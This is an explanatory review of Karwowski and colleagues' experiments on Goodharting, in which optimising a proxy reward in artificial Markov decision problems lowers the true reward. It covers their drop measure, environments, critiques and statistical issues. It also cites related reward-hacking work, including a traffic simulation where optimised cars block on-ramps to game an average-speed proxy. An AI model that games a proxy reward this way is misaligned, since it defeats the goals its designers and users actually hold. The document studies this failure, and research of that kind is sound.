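# How often optimising a proxy reward lowers the true reward: the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues

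## What Goodharting is and how to measure a drop in true reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act so that it collects as much numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to write that reward down or estimate it from data, and for most complex tasks the result only approximates what the designer wants. The agent therefore optimises a proxy for the true reward, which is the one the designer had in mind, and optimising the proxy harder can lower the true reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in small artificial decision problems in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward finished below a level it had already reached.

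Jacek Karwowski, Oliver Hayman, Xingjian Bai, Klaus Kiendlhofer, Charlie Griffin and Joar Skalse did the research as a project of Oxford AI Safety Hub Labs, with Skalse as mentor, and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Karwowski began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford in 2022.

### Decision problems with two rewards

Each problem in the study is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after taking a given action in a given state. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a robot on a grid, for example, the squares are the states, the moves are the actions, and the transition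 probabilities include the chance that the robot slips. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, but only about 0.1% as much when γ = 0.5, which leaves the agent almost indifferent to it.

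Karwowski and colleagues give each environment two rewards, a true reward R₀ and a proxy R₁, so every policy has two returns. They optimise a policy using only the proxy, then measure its return under the true reward. The main reason for using invented problems is that nobody can take this measurement in a real application, where no one has managed to write down the true reward.

### A rise, a turning point and a fall

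Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1984. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the usual example, exam marks track understanding reasonably well when the stakes are low, but some students find ways to raise their marks without understanding more once the stakes are high enough.

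To study Goodhart's law experimentally, Karwowski and colleagues plot the true return against how strongly they optimise the proxy. They call it Goodharting when the curve rises to a critical point and then falls. The initial rise is required, so a proxy that lowers the true return from the start is a bad proxy but not a case of Goodharting.

Goodharting is narrower than "reward hacking" or "reward gaming", which are loose terms for an agent finding an unintended way to score well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return. They proved that, when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. Counting hackable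 proxies would therefore give a figure near 100% in any environment. The criterion covers every pair of policies, including many that no optimiser would visit one after the other. Goodharting concerns only the policies on the optimiser's path, so the proof doesn't settle how often it occurs, but experiments can measure it.

### Two ways of setting the pressure

Drawing the curve requires a way to vary the amount of optimisation from none to complete. Karwowski and colleagues use two, and both depend on a regularisation strength α, a positive number that keeps the policy random.

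Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises the reward plus α times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. Entropy measures randomness: it is zero when the policy always takes the same action in a state, and greatest when all actions are equally likely. With a large α the bonus for randomness swamps the reward and the best policy is nearly uniform. As α shrinks towards zero the policy approaches one that is optimal for the proxy. (The entropy bonus is the same thing, up to a constant, as a penalty for moving away from the uniformly random policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from a penalty of this form, with the original language model in place of the random policy, and study the same rise and fall.)

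Under Boltzmann rationality, the policy instead picks each action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q⋆(s, a)/α). Here Q⋆(s, a) is the optimal action value, the proxy return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A large α again makes the choice nearly uniform, and a small α puts almost all the probability on the best action.

Boltzmann values are calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, even though it will keep choosing partly at random. Maximal causal entropy accounts for that later randomness, so at moderate α an agent of this kind tends to avoid states where a random action could lose a lot of reward. If both methods give a similar frequency of Goodharting, the result is less likely to be an artefact of how one method varies optimisation pressure.

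Both cases use value iteration, a standard method for MDPs whose transition probabilities are known. It starts with a guess at the value of each state, replaces each guess with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and repeats until the values settle, in this experiment to within 0.001. For maximal causal entropy, a smoothed maximum that includes the entropy bonus replaces the ordinary one. The experiment therefore involves no neural network and no learning from samples. Each point on the curve is a separate policy, computed for its own value of α, rather than a stage in a single training run.

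Because α runs from infinity down to zero, Karwowski and colleagues convert it to an optimisation pressure λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 (the random policy) to 1 (a policy optimal for the proxy). Near the top of this scale, large relative changes in α make little difference to λ. An α of 0.69 gives λ = 0.50, but cutting α about tenfold, from 0.11 to 0.01, raises λ only from 0.90 to 0.99. The main experiment uses 7 pressures between 0.01 and 0.75 and 20 between 0.80 and 0.99. (The published description gives λ = −log x for these values x, but that expression gives α, so x must be the pressure.) Below, a run means one environment, one true reward, one proxy and one of the two methods, followed through all the pressures.

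### The normalised drop height

The size of the fall needs a common scale. Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst possible policy has return 0 and the best has return 1. They then define the normalised drop height, or NDH, as the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure:

NDH = max over λ of J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

An NDH of 0.2 means that the last stretch of optimisation lowered the true reward by a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies. Rescaling also makes a pressure of 0.9 comparable across problems. Without a common scale it wouldn't be, because doubling a reward has the same effect on the policy as halving α.

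Anyone reproducing the work should use the definition in the main text of the ICLR version. The first preprint and Appendix C of the ICLR version reverse the subtraction, which makes every drop negative or zero.

### An example with three actions

A single choice between three actions is enough to produce the whole pattern. The following example is illustrative and is not one of the published runs. Suppose the proxy pays 1 for action A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, while the true reward is 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The proxy correctly rates C as bad but wrongly places A just above B. With only one step to take, Q⋆ equals the proxy reward, so both methods reduce to the same softmax policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(proxy/α).

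| Pressure λ | 1/α | Prob. of A | Prob. of B | Prob. of C | Proxy return | True return | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.112 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.059 |
| 0.75 | 3.48 | 0.576 | 0.407 | 0.018 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | 9.49 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.97 | 0.64 | −0.010 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.99 | 0.56 | −0.005 |
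| 1 | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The proxy return rises throughout as λ increases. The true return rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 near λ = 0.75 and then falls back to 0.50, so the NDH is about 0.19.

Half of that fall happens above λ = 0.93. An experimenter whose grid stopped at 0.90 would compare 0.69 with 0.64 and record a drop of about 0.055, less than a third of the real one. A grid that runs to 0.99 captures essentially all of the fall here, but it wouldn't for every choice of rewards. If the proxy reward for B were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the policy at λ = 0.99 would still choose B about 27% of the time, and the experimenter would record a drop of 0.11 instead of the full 0.24. An experiment misses any fall or recovery that begins after its last grid point.

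Why does the curve turn where it does? Write β for 1/α, q for the proxy reward of an action, r for its true reward and p for its probability under the current policy. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

dp/dβ = p (q − q̄)

where q̄ is the average proxy reward under the current policy. Actions that score above the average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by r and adding up over the actions gives the slope of the true return:

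d E[r]/dβ = Σ p r (q − q̄) = Cov(r, q)

The slope is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same identity for any distribution reweighted exponentially by a score. Since λ increases with β, the true return begins to fall at the pressure where this covariance turns negative.

The covariance also splits into one term for each pair of actions, which in the example comes to

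Cov = 0.5 p(A) p(C) + 0.9 p(B) p(C) − 0.05 p(A) p(B)

Both positive terms contain the probability of C. At the start they dominate easily: the correlation between the two rewards under the random policy is 0.82, which most people would accept as a decent proxy. But the optimiser's early gains come from abandoning C, and once the probability of C is below about 1.8% the only comparison left with any weight is the one between A and B, where the proxy has the order wrong. Neither reward has changed in the meantime. What people describe as the correlation "breaking down" is, in this case, a fixed pair of rewards under a shifting set of weights. (With several steps the formula is messier, because a change of policy in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others.)

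The same example shows how NDH differs from another current definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy and the true reward must correlate under the base policy, and the optimised policy must earn less true reward than the base policy does. If the base is the random policy, both it and the fully optimised policy earn 0.50, so by their definition no hacking has occurred, although the NDH is 0.19. If the true reward of A were 0.4 instead of 0.5, both definitions would apply. A developer deciding whether to use a proxy at all needs the comparison with the base policy. NDH suits the decision of when to stop optimising, because it compares the end of the curve with its highest point.

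### What NDH leaves out, and four alternatives

NDH is positive whenever the curve ends below its highest point, even if it did not rise before it fell. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and decline from the start. NDH is zero for steady improvement, but positive for decline from the start and for a fall followed by an incomplete recovery. Karwowski and colleagues set these last two cases aside because, they argue, the true return almost always rises at first unless the two rewards point in broadly opposite directions.

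NDH can also miss a drop in true return. For example, four actions might have proxy rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0, and true rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. As optimisation increases, the softmax policy's true return rises from 0.50 to 0.63, falls to 0.58, and then rises to 1. Someone who stopped at 0.58 would have got a higher true return with less optimisation, but NDH is zero because the curve ends at its highest point.

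In Appendix C the authors compare NDH with four other scores for the same curve:

- Simple integration multiplies the area under the true-return curve before the peak by the area after it. It is large when the peak sits well inside the range, but for a given rise a deeper fall makes it smaller.
- Weighted correlation-anticorrelation combines how consistently the true return rises before the peak with how consistently it falls afterwards, and gives most weight to peaks near the middle of the pressure range.
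- The regression angle uses the steepness of two straight lines, one fitted on each side of the peak.
- Relative weighted integration brings in a second curve, the true return of a policy optimised for the true reward itself, and multiplies the gap between the two curves before the peak by the gap after it. (The weights in the printed formula cancel out.)

The printed formulas for the correlation score and the regression angle give zero for a curve that falls steadily after its peak. This is probably a sign error, like the one in the same appendix's formula for NDH, and anyone reimplementing the formulas would have to correct it.

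Karwowski and colleagues looked at the curves that scored highest on each of the five measures and judged that, for every measure, these curves showed what they would intuitively call strong Goodharting. The measures also correlated highly with one another, so they kept NDH, the simplest. This reasonably supports using NDH to rank drops by size, but it has less bearing on the 19.3%, which depends only on whether NDH is above zero.

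Karwowski and colleagues computed the correlations only over cases in which the drop came after λ = 0.3, "to avoid selecting adversarial examples", so agreement among the measures is untested on curves that peak early, where a long decline follows a short rise. The sample size is also unclear. The appendix gives it as 40,000 environments, but the six groups it lists, two of 1,000 and four of 500, add up to 4,000.

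## Choosing the environments, the true rewards and the proxies

The 19.3% figure is an average over invented problems, so it depends on the choice of problems. Karwowski and colleagues used four families of environment and three ways of drawing a reward at random. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random reward.

### Four families of environment

Gridworld is an n × n grid, with n from 2 to 14. The agent has five actions: up, right, down, left and wait. Moves always succeed, except that a move off the edge leaves the agent where it is. The upper-left and lower-right corners are terminal states, which the agent cannot leave.

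Cliff is a variant of Gridworld based on an example in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The agent tries to reach the lower-right corner, and the bottom row forms a cliff. Any move next to the cliff has a 0.5 probability of ending in a fall.

The states in RandomMDP have no spatial layout. The number of states is a power of two from 2 to 512, there are two, three or four actions, and two of the states are terminal. For each state and action, the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. In a large RandomMDP, every action therefore spreads the probability of the next state across the whole state space, so the choice of action matters little. With 512 states and rewards spread evenly between −1 and 0, the expected reward on the next step has a standard deviation of only about 0.013 across actions. Rescaling returns to run from 0 to 1 stretches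 the resulting small differences in return to fill that range.

TreeMDP is a binary tree. The agent starts at the root, and each of its two actions leads to one of the two nodes below. Half of the leaves are terminal and the rest lead back to the root. In one version, the first half of the leaves are terminal, so the agent's first move determines whether it stops or returns. In the other, every second leaf is terminal, so the last move determines this. The stated depths are 2 to 9. Depth seems to count levels, since a published example of depth 3 has its first and second leaves terminal. If so, the trees have between 3 and 511 states.

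Karwowski and colleagues give no starting distribution for the grids or for RandomMDP, and they don't say whether the agent collects a terminal state's reward once or at every later step, so anyone rebuilding these environments has to choose. At γ = 0.99, a reward collected at every later step counts 100 times as much as one collected once. The smallest RandomMDP has two states, both terminal, so the agent has nothing to decide and the true return cannot drop. If the experiment included that size, it accounts for 1,200 of the 30,400 runs, and leaving it out would raise the share of runs in which the true return drops from 19.3% to about 20.1%.

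### Three ways to draw a reward

Every reward in the main experiment depends only on the state. Under the Terminal scheme, each terminal state gets a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every other state gets one between −1 and 0, so the agent loses reward at each step until it reaches a terminal state. RandomMDP, TreeMDP and half of the Gridworld problems use this scheme.

The Cliff environment has its own reward scheme, with values between −5 and 0 for cliff cells, between −1 and 0 for other non-terminal cells, and between 0 and 1 for the goal. The remaining Gridworld problems use the Path scheme, which starts with a random route from the upper-left corner to the lower-right one, using only moves right and down. Cells on the route have a reward of 0, cells off it have values between −1 and 0, and the terminal state has a value between 0 and 1.

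(Karwowski and colleagues describe these rewards as depending on the next state, but their formula, R(s, a) = R(s), uses the current one. The choice makes no difference to how policies rank. If r is the value of a state, the sum of γᵗ(γ r(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ)) over a whole path collapses to −r(s₀), which no policy can change.)

### From two random rewards to ten proxies

For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues draw two rewards, R₀ and R₁, from the same scheme. R₀ is the true reward. They set a random fraction σ of the values to zero, and then mix the two:

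R_t = (1 − t) R₀ + t R₁

Ten values of t between 0 and 1 give ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. If R₀ and R₁ are at right angles and have equal length, the angle θ between the true reward and the proxy satisfies tan θ = t/(1 − t). The angle is about 6 degrees at t = 0.1, 45 degrees at t = 0.5 and 84 degrees at t = 0.9. If the values of t are evenly spaced, about half of the proxies lie within 45 degrees of the true reward.

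The published description does not give the ten values of t. This matters a little because, if they include t = 0, a tenth of the proxies are the true reward itself. Those runs finish at the best possible true return, so their drop is zero by construction.

Karwowski and colleagues justify the mixing by noting that a mixture of two possible rewards is also a possible reward (the set of possible rewards is convex). That holds for the Terminal and Cliff ranges. For Path it holds only if R₀ and R₁ share the same free route, because a mixture of two different routes leaves free only the cells they have in common. Besides getting some values wrong, a mixed proxy gives non-zero values to some states where the true reward is zero, because a mixed value is zero only where both rewards are zero. If the zeros fall independently at σ = 0.9, the true reward is non-zero in 10% of states and the proxy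 in 19%.

### The projected angle

The angle between a proxy and the true reward, each written as a vector with one entry for each state and action, can be a misleading measure of how far apart they are. Two rewards can look very different and still rank every policy the same way. Adding 5 to every entry, for instance, gives all policies the same bonus.

The occupancy measure makes it possible to identify all such differences. For a policy π it is

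η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted frequency with which π takes action a in state s. The return is then a plain weighted sum, J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a). Not every set of frequencies is possible. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it. That is one linear equation per state, which can be written together as Aη = μ, where μ is the starting distribution. The equations leave |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions in which policies can differ.

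Any part of a reward that lies outside those dimensions contributes the same return to every policy. Karwowski and colleagues remove it with the projection

M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

and define the projected angle as the angle between MR₀ and MR₁. The discarded parts are exactly the rewards of the form γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s), where s′ is the next state and φ is any function of the state. Researchers call adding such a term potential shaping. A constant reward is the special case where φ is constant.

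Karwowski and colleagues prove that the projected angle is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, which is the main reason for using it. It belongs to a family of reward distances called STARC metrics, which Skalse introduced with other co-authors in 2023.

The three-action example from the previous section shows the effect. Its true reward is (0.5, 1, 0) and its proxy is (1, 0.9, 0). The raw angle between them is about 21 degrees. Because the example has only one decision, the projection just subtracts each reward's average, which increases the angle to 35 degrees. The cosine of this angle, 0.82, equals the correlation between the two rewards under the random policy.

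### Whether two random rewards are nearly orthogonal

Karwowski and colleagues say that two random vectors in high dimensions are approximately orthogonal, so the mixtures span a range of distances. This holds when the entries average zero, but entries drawn between −1 and 0 average −0.5. The mean product of two such entries is 1/4 and the mean square is 1/3, so the vectors have a cosine near 0.75 and an angle near 41 degrees, however many entries they have. The projection corrects this by removing the constant that both vectors share.

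It does not necessarily remove everything they share. Under the Terminal scheme both rewards are positive at terminal states and negative elsewhere. Let p be the proportion of terminal states and k = 1 − σ the proportion of values that survive the zeroing. If the zeros in the two rewards are independent, subtracting the averages leaves a typical cosine of about

p(1 − p)k / [ p(1 − p)k + 1/3 − k/4 ]

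With two terminal states and σ = 0.1, this comes to 0.68 for 4 states, 0.48 for 16 and 0.03 for 512. In a large RandomMDP or Gridworld, then, the remark holds. In TreeMDP about a quarter of the states are terminal at any size, and the cosine stays near 0.61, an angle of 52 degrees. Cliff rewards also keep a common pattern, since both make the cliff expensive: on a 14 × 14 grid with σ = 0.1 the same calculation gives about 0.44. (These figures subtract only the average. The full projection also discards other parts that no policy can affect, so the actual angles will differ somewhat.)

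The angle between R₀ and a mixture cannot exceed the angle between R₀ and R₁. The most distant proxy in a tree may therefore be much closer to the true reward than the most distant proxy in a large RandomMDP. This could partly explain any difference between families in how often the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues similarly warn that other parameters vary between the families and could produce spurious correlations.

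### How the runs add up to 30,400

Call each combination of environment size, number of actions, tree type and reward scheme a setting. Karwowski and colleagues combine every setting with four discount factors (0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) and five values of σ (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). With ten proxies each, that makes 200 runs per setting under each optimisation method. The ranges in the text imply one set of totals, and a results table in the appendix contains another:

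| Environment and reward | Settings in the text | Runs per method implied | Runs per method in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, Terminal | 13 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Gridworld, Path | 13 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Cliff | 8 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| RandomMDP | 27 | 5,400 | 5,320 |
| TreeMDP | 16 | 3,200 | 1,920 |
| Total | 77 | 15,400 | 15,040 |

With two methods, these totals double to 30,800 and 30,080. The appendix table omits 320 runs in which the code for a separate early-stopping test failed numerically, and adding them back gives exactly 30,400. The text must therefore be wrong about some of the ranges. The numbers fit if Cliff used the same 13 grid sizes as Gridworld and the trees had five depths instead of eight. The missing runs then come to 80 per method in both RandomMDP and TreeMDP.

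On that reconstruction, the three grid-based groups supply 51% of the runs, RandomMDP 36% and TreeMDP 13%. These weights reflect how many sizes Karwowski and colleagues happened to try in each family, and a different mix could give a different average.

The runs are also far from independent. Each draw of an environment and a pair of rewards supplies 20 runs, from ten proxies and two methods, so the 30,400 runs come from about 1,520 draws, one for each combination of setting, discount factor and σ. The standard error of the 19.3% would be about 0.2 percentage points if all the runs were independent, and about 1.0 if the 20 runs in a draw always gave the same result. The true value lies between these, so chance is a smaller source of uncertainty than the choice of problems. With only one draw per combination, it is hard to isolate the effect of any single parameter, so Karwowski and colleagues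 generated separate datasets to do that.

Each run needs a policy at each of the 27 pressures, or about 820,000 policies in total across all runs. Together, the large-scale experiments took about 100 hours on a 64-core machine and another 100 hours on an 8-core machine.

### Objections to the angle and to random rewards

John Wentworth made the most serious criticism of the approach in a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post about the work. He argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that stop working outside familiar conditions, and that a proxy which is close to the truth everywhere is harmless. If every outcome's proxy value is within ε of its true value, then the outcome with the highest proxy value has a true value within 2ε of the best, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. In the standard story of the British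 bounty on dead snakes, by contrast, the bounty stopped serving its purpose once people began to farm snakes. Wentworth objected that a bound on the angle assumes the proxy is a good approximation, when the real problem is that it isn't.

One of the co-authors conceded part of this, agreeing that the angle gives every state and action the same weight, whereas a policy visits only some of them. Two rewards can therefore seem similar on familiar behaviour but be separated by a large angle, and this is probably true of many everyday cases of Goodhart's law. The co-author also defended the equal weighting, arguing that the angle captures something about generalisation because a small angle means the rewards agree across most states and actions, including those that current behaviour never reaches.

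A small angle between the proxy and the true reward doesn't guarantee that they are close everywhere. The angle averages the errors, while Wentworth's 2ε argument requires a limit on the largest one. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice among 100 actions with proxy rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the true rewards are identical except that the top action is worth 0. The projected angle is only about 20 degrees. Yet under softmax optimisation of the proxy, the true return rises to about 0.8 and then falls to zero, as the policy settles on the one action that the proxy gets wrong.

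The experiment's proxies range from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the true reward, so it doesn't assume a small angle between them. But it has no equivalent of Wentworth's familiar regime. The proxy differs from the true reward by t(R₁ − R₀), which varies randomly across states and doesn't tend to be larger in those that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches. A proxy that fails mainly in unfamiliar states, as in the snake farm example, can therefore occur only by accident. This makes the 19.3% figure weak evidence about proxies that people designed or trained on familiar cases.

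Another commenter, who had worked with the same geometry during a doctorate, called drawing rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". The commenter pointed out that random rewards in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so Goodharting will look like the general case. Mixing partly addresses this objection, because most of the proxies are at angles well below 90 degrees to the true reward. But the true rewards are still random, and apart from the cliff and the free route, they have little of the structure of tasks people want done.

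### Proxies defined by correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues build the familiar regime into their definition by requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. States that the base policy never reaches have no weight in the correlation r, so the two rewards may differ there by any amount.

For a single decision with a uniformly random base policy, this correlation equals the cosine of the projected angle. In longer problems the two measures differ. The correlation depends on the base policy's occupancy measure, which suits Wentworth's examples better. But potential shaping can change the correlation without changing the ranking of policies, whereas it doesn't change the projected angle.

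In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the true reward is based on commuting time and the proxy on average speed. The two correlate under normal driving. When the proxy was optimised, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left cars waiting on the ramps. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400. Optimising the proxy without restraint left the true reward below its base-policy level in all five of their environments. The other four were pandemic control, insulin dosing, a language model and a small gridworld. This result is not comparable with Karwowski and colleagues' 19.3%, because Laidlaw and colleagues took their environments from earlier work on reward hacking and related failures. Karwowski and colleagues sampled artificial problems without first checking for a drop in true reward, so they could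 estimate a frequency, at least for that artificial population.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy, rather than a single true reward. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in states that the reference policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

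In one test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation and recorded how well already trained policies did on average in the traffic and pandemic simulations. This is closer to the sampling that Karwowski and colleagues did, but it reverses the roles by keeping the policy fixed while the true reward varies. The test measures how a finished policy would do if its designers had misjudged the goal, but not whether stopping the optimisation earlier would have given better results.

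## How often and how far the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues found an NDH above zero in 19.3% of their 30,400 runs, or about 5,900. In the other 24,500 or so, the true return was highest at the end of the curve, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The proxy could still be harmful in those runs. For example, a curve that climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 and stays there has an NDH of zero, even though the best policy for the true reward would reach 1.

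Karwowski and colleagues call Goodharting "pervasive" in a section heading and write in the introduction that it occurs "with high probability". Where they report the measured frequency, they write "common (albeit not universal)", and in their blog post they write "quite often". The two milder phrases fit the measured frequency. To a mathematician, "with high probability" means a probability close to 1, but four runs in five had no drop.

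"Pervasive" might be fair if it referred to environments instead of runs. Each environment has ten proxies. If only the two most distant proxies in each environment caused a drop, Goodharting would occur in every environment but in only 20% of runs. Karwowski and colleagues don't report how many environments had at least one drop, so we can't tell from the published data whether Goodharting was pervasive in this sense.

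### What the average combines

The 19.3% figure pools runs from three grid-based groups (about half the total), RandomMDP (36%) and trees (13%). Karwowski and colleagues plot the rate for each family but don't print the values, and very different family rates could produce the same average. For example, if the true reward never fell in RandomMDP, it would have to fall in 30% of the other runs, but only in 8% of them if it fell in 40% of the RandomMDP runs.

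The average also covers proxies that range from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the true reward. The main experiment doesn't give separate rates for proxies at different distances from the true reward, which someone using a particular proxy would want.

The choice of optimisation method seems to matter much less. Maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality gave similar results, though it would be useful to know how often the true reward fell under one method but not the other, since two methods can fail equally often but on different proxies.

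### Most drops were small

The 19.3% includes every drop, however small. Some of the smallest may be numerical error, since value iteration stops slightly short of the exact answer.

Karwowski and colleagues found that, among the runs with a drop, NDH roughly follows an exponential distribution. Small drops are the most common, and drops become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in size. Under this distribution, half of the drops are smaller than about 0.7 times the average, and about 5% are more than three times the average.

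They don't print the average, but it makes a large difference to any stricter count. The table below assumes an exactly exponential distribution and tries two possible averages:

| Smallest drop that counts | Rate if the average drop is 0.02 | Rate if the average drop is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 0.01 | 11.7% | 15.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 2.6% |

A developer who could tolerate losing 5% of the return range would therefore see a problem in 1 in 60 to 1 in 14 runs, if the average lies between these two values.

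### Varying one parameter at a time

Karwowski and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what makes drops larger. They started from a standard population of RandomMDP problems with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions, 1 to 4 terminal states and γ = 0.9. They then varied one parameter at a time and fitted a straight line to NDH, apparently counting runs without a drop as zeros.

The table gives the correlation r between each parameter and NDH, and r², the share of the variation in NDH that the line accounts for. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the parameter had no effect. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

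| Parameter | r | Share of variation | Printed p-value | p-value for 1,000 independent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected angle | 0.29 | 8.4% | about 10⁻¹⁸⁷ | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Sparsity σ | −0.09 | 0.8% | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.004 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.07 | 0.5% | about 10⁻¹² | 0.02 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 |
| Determinism | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Number of states (larger range) | −0.01 | 0.01% | 0.26 | 0.71 |

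The projected angle has by far the strongest relationship with NDH. The fitted line is

average NDH = 0.0239 × angle − 0.0078

The angle must be in radians or something close to them, because in degrees the line would predict an NDH above 2 at a right angle, and NDH cannot exceed 1. With radians, it predicts about 0.011 at 45 degrees and 0.030 at 90 degrees. So even when the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, the predicted loss from over-optimising averages only about 3% of the return range across runs with and without a drop. The line also predicts negative values below 19 degrees, which are impossible, so the real relationship must be curved.

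The right-angle figure also relies on a part of the data with few proxies. In any straight-line fit, the width of the intercept's confidence interval divided by the width of the slope's equals the root-mean-square of the variable on the horizontal axis. As a check, the discount factor varied evenly between 0 and 1, so its ratio should be about 0.58, and the printed intervals give 0.57. For the angle, they give 0.68 radians, or 39 degrees. Angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees would give 52 degrees, so proxies near a right angle must have been fairly scarce.

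More distant proxies also reach their peak earlier (r = −0.34). The fitted peak is at a pressure of 0.91 for an angle of 45 degrees and 0.83 for a right angle, and it approaches 0.99 as the angle shrinks to zero. Since 0.99 is the highest pressure tried, the experiment would miss many of the latest drops, and these belong mostly to the proxies closest to the true reward. (The 25 pressures were "spaced equally (on a log scale)" between 0.01 and 0.99. This probably refers to α, because equal steps in log λ would leave no pressure between 0.82 and 0.99.)

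The printed correlations and intervals also suggest a drop rate that the paper doesn't report. They imply about 4,300 data points for the peak statistics and about 9,750 for the regression of NDH on the angle. If the 4,300 are the runs in which the true return peaked before the end, and both sets come from the same data, the true reward fell in about 44% of runs, more than twice the headline rate. The average drop in those runs would be at most about 0.02. If so, a rate that counts every tiny drop could vary widely with the set of problems tested.

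### Ten proxies from one environment

The captions for these results give N = 1000, but the p-values don't fit that sample size. For the discount factor, r = 0.071 with 1,000 points gives a p-value of about 0.02, while the printed value of about 10⁻¹² requires roughly 10,000 points. Karwowski and colleagues probably generated 1,000 environments, drew ten proxies in each, and treated all 10,000 results as independent. Ten proxies per environment would also explain the gap between 40,000 and 4,000 in their comparison of drop measures.

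Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, define it as having more data points than genuine replicates but analysing them all as independent. For example, ten proxies in one environment all share the same number of actions, so they give much less information about the effect of that number than ten separate environments would.

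Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. He uses a clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly results within a group resemble each other. One example is MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, so its groups are the same size as those here. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. For a reading test with larger groups, the ratio was just over 3.

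With groups of ten, the ratio can reach √10, or about 3.2, if all ten results move together. The last column of the table shows this worst case. The effect of the angle remains clearly significant, and those of sparsity and the discount factor probably remain significant too. The effect of the number of actions just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and that of determinism misses it by a wide margin. The correct values lie between the two columns, because a near proxy and a distant one in the same environment often behave differently.

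### Significant effects and large ones

Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions "suprisingly significant" (their spelling). Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, explain why a tiny p-value is a poor reason for surprise. They simulated two groups and found that the p-values became extremely small as the total sample grew from 100 to 9,000, even though the difference between the groups stayed at 0.15 standard deviations.

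Here the number of actions accounts for 0.4% of the variation in NDH. Going from 2 actions to 16 lowers the predicted NDH from 0.0085 to 0.0070, a change of 0.15% of the return range. The data probably covered a wider range of action counts, since the confidence intervals imply a root-mean-square of about 38 actions. With 65 actions, the predicted NDH is only 0.0016. That would be a large fall relative to the average drop, though still under 1% of the return range, so the effect may be real and worth a cleaner test.

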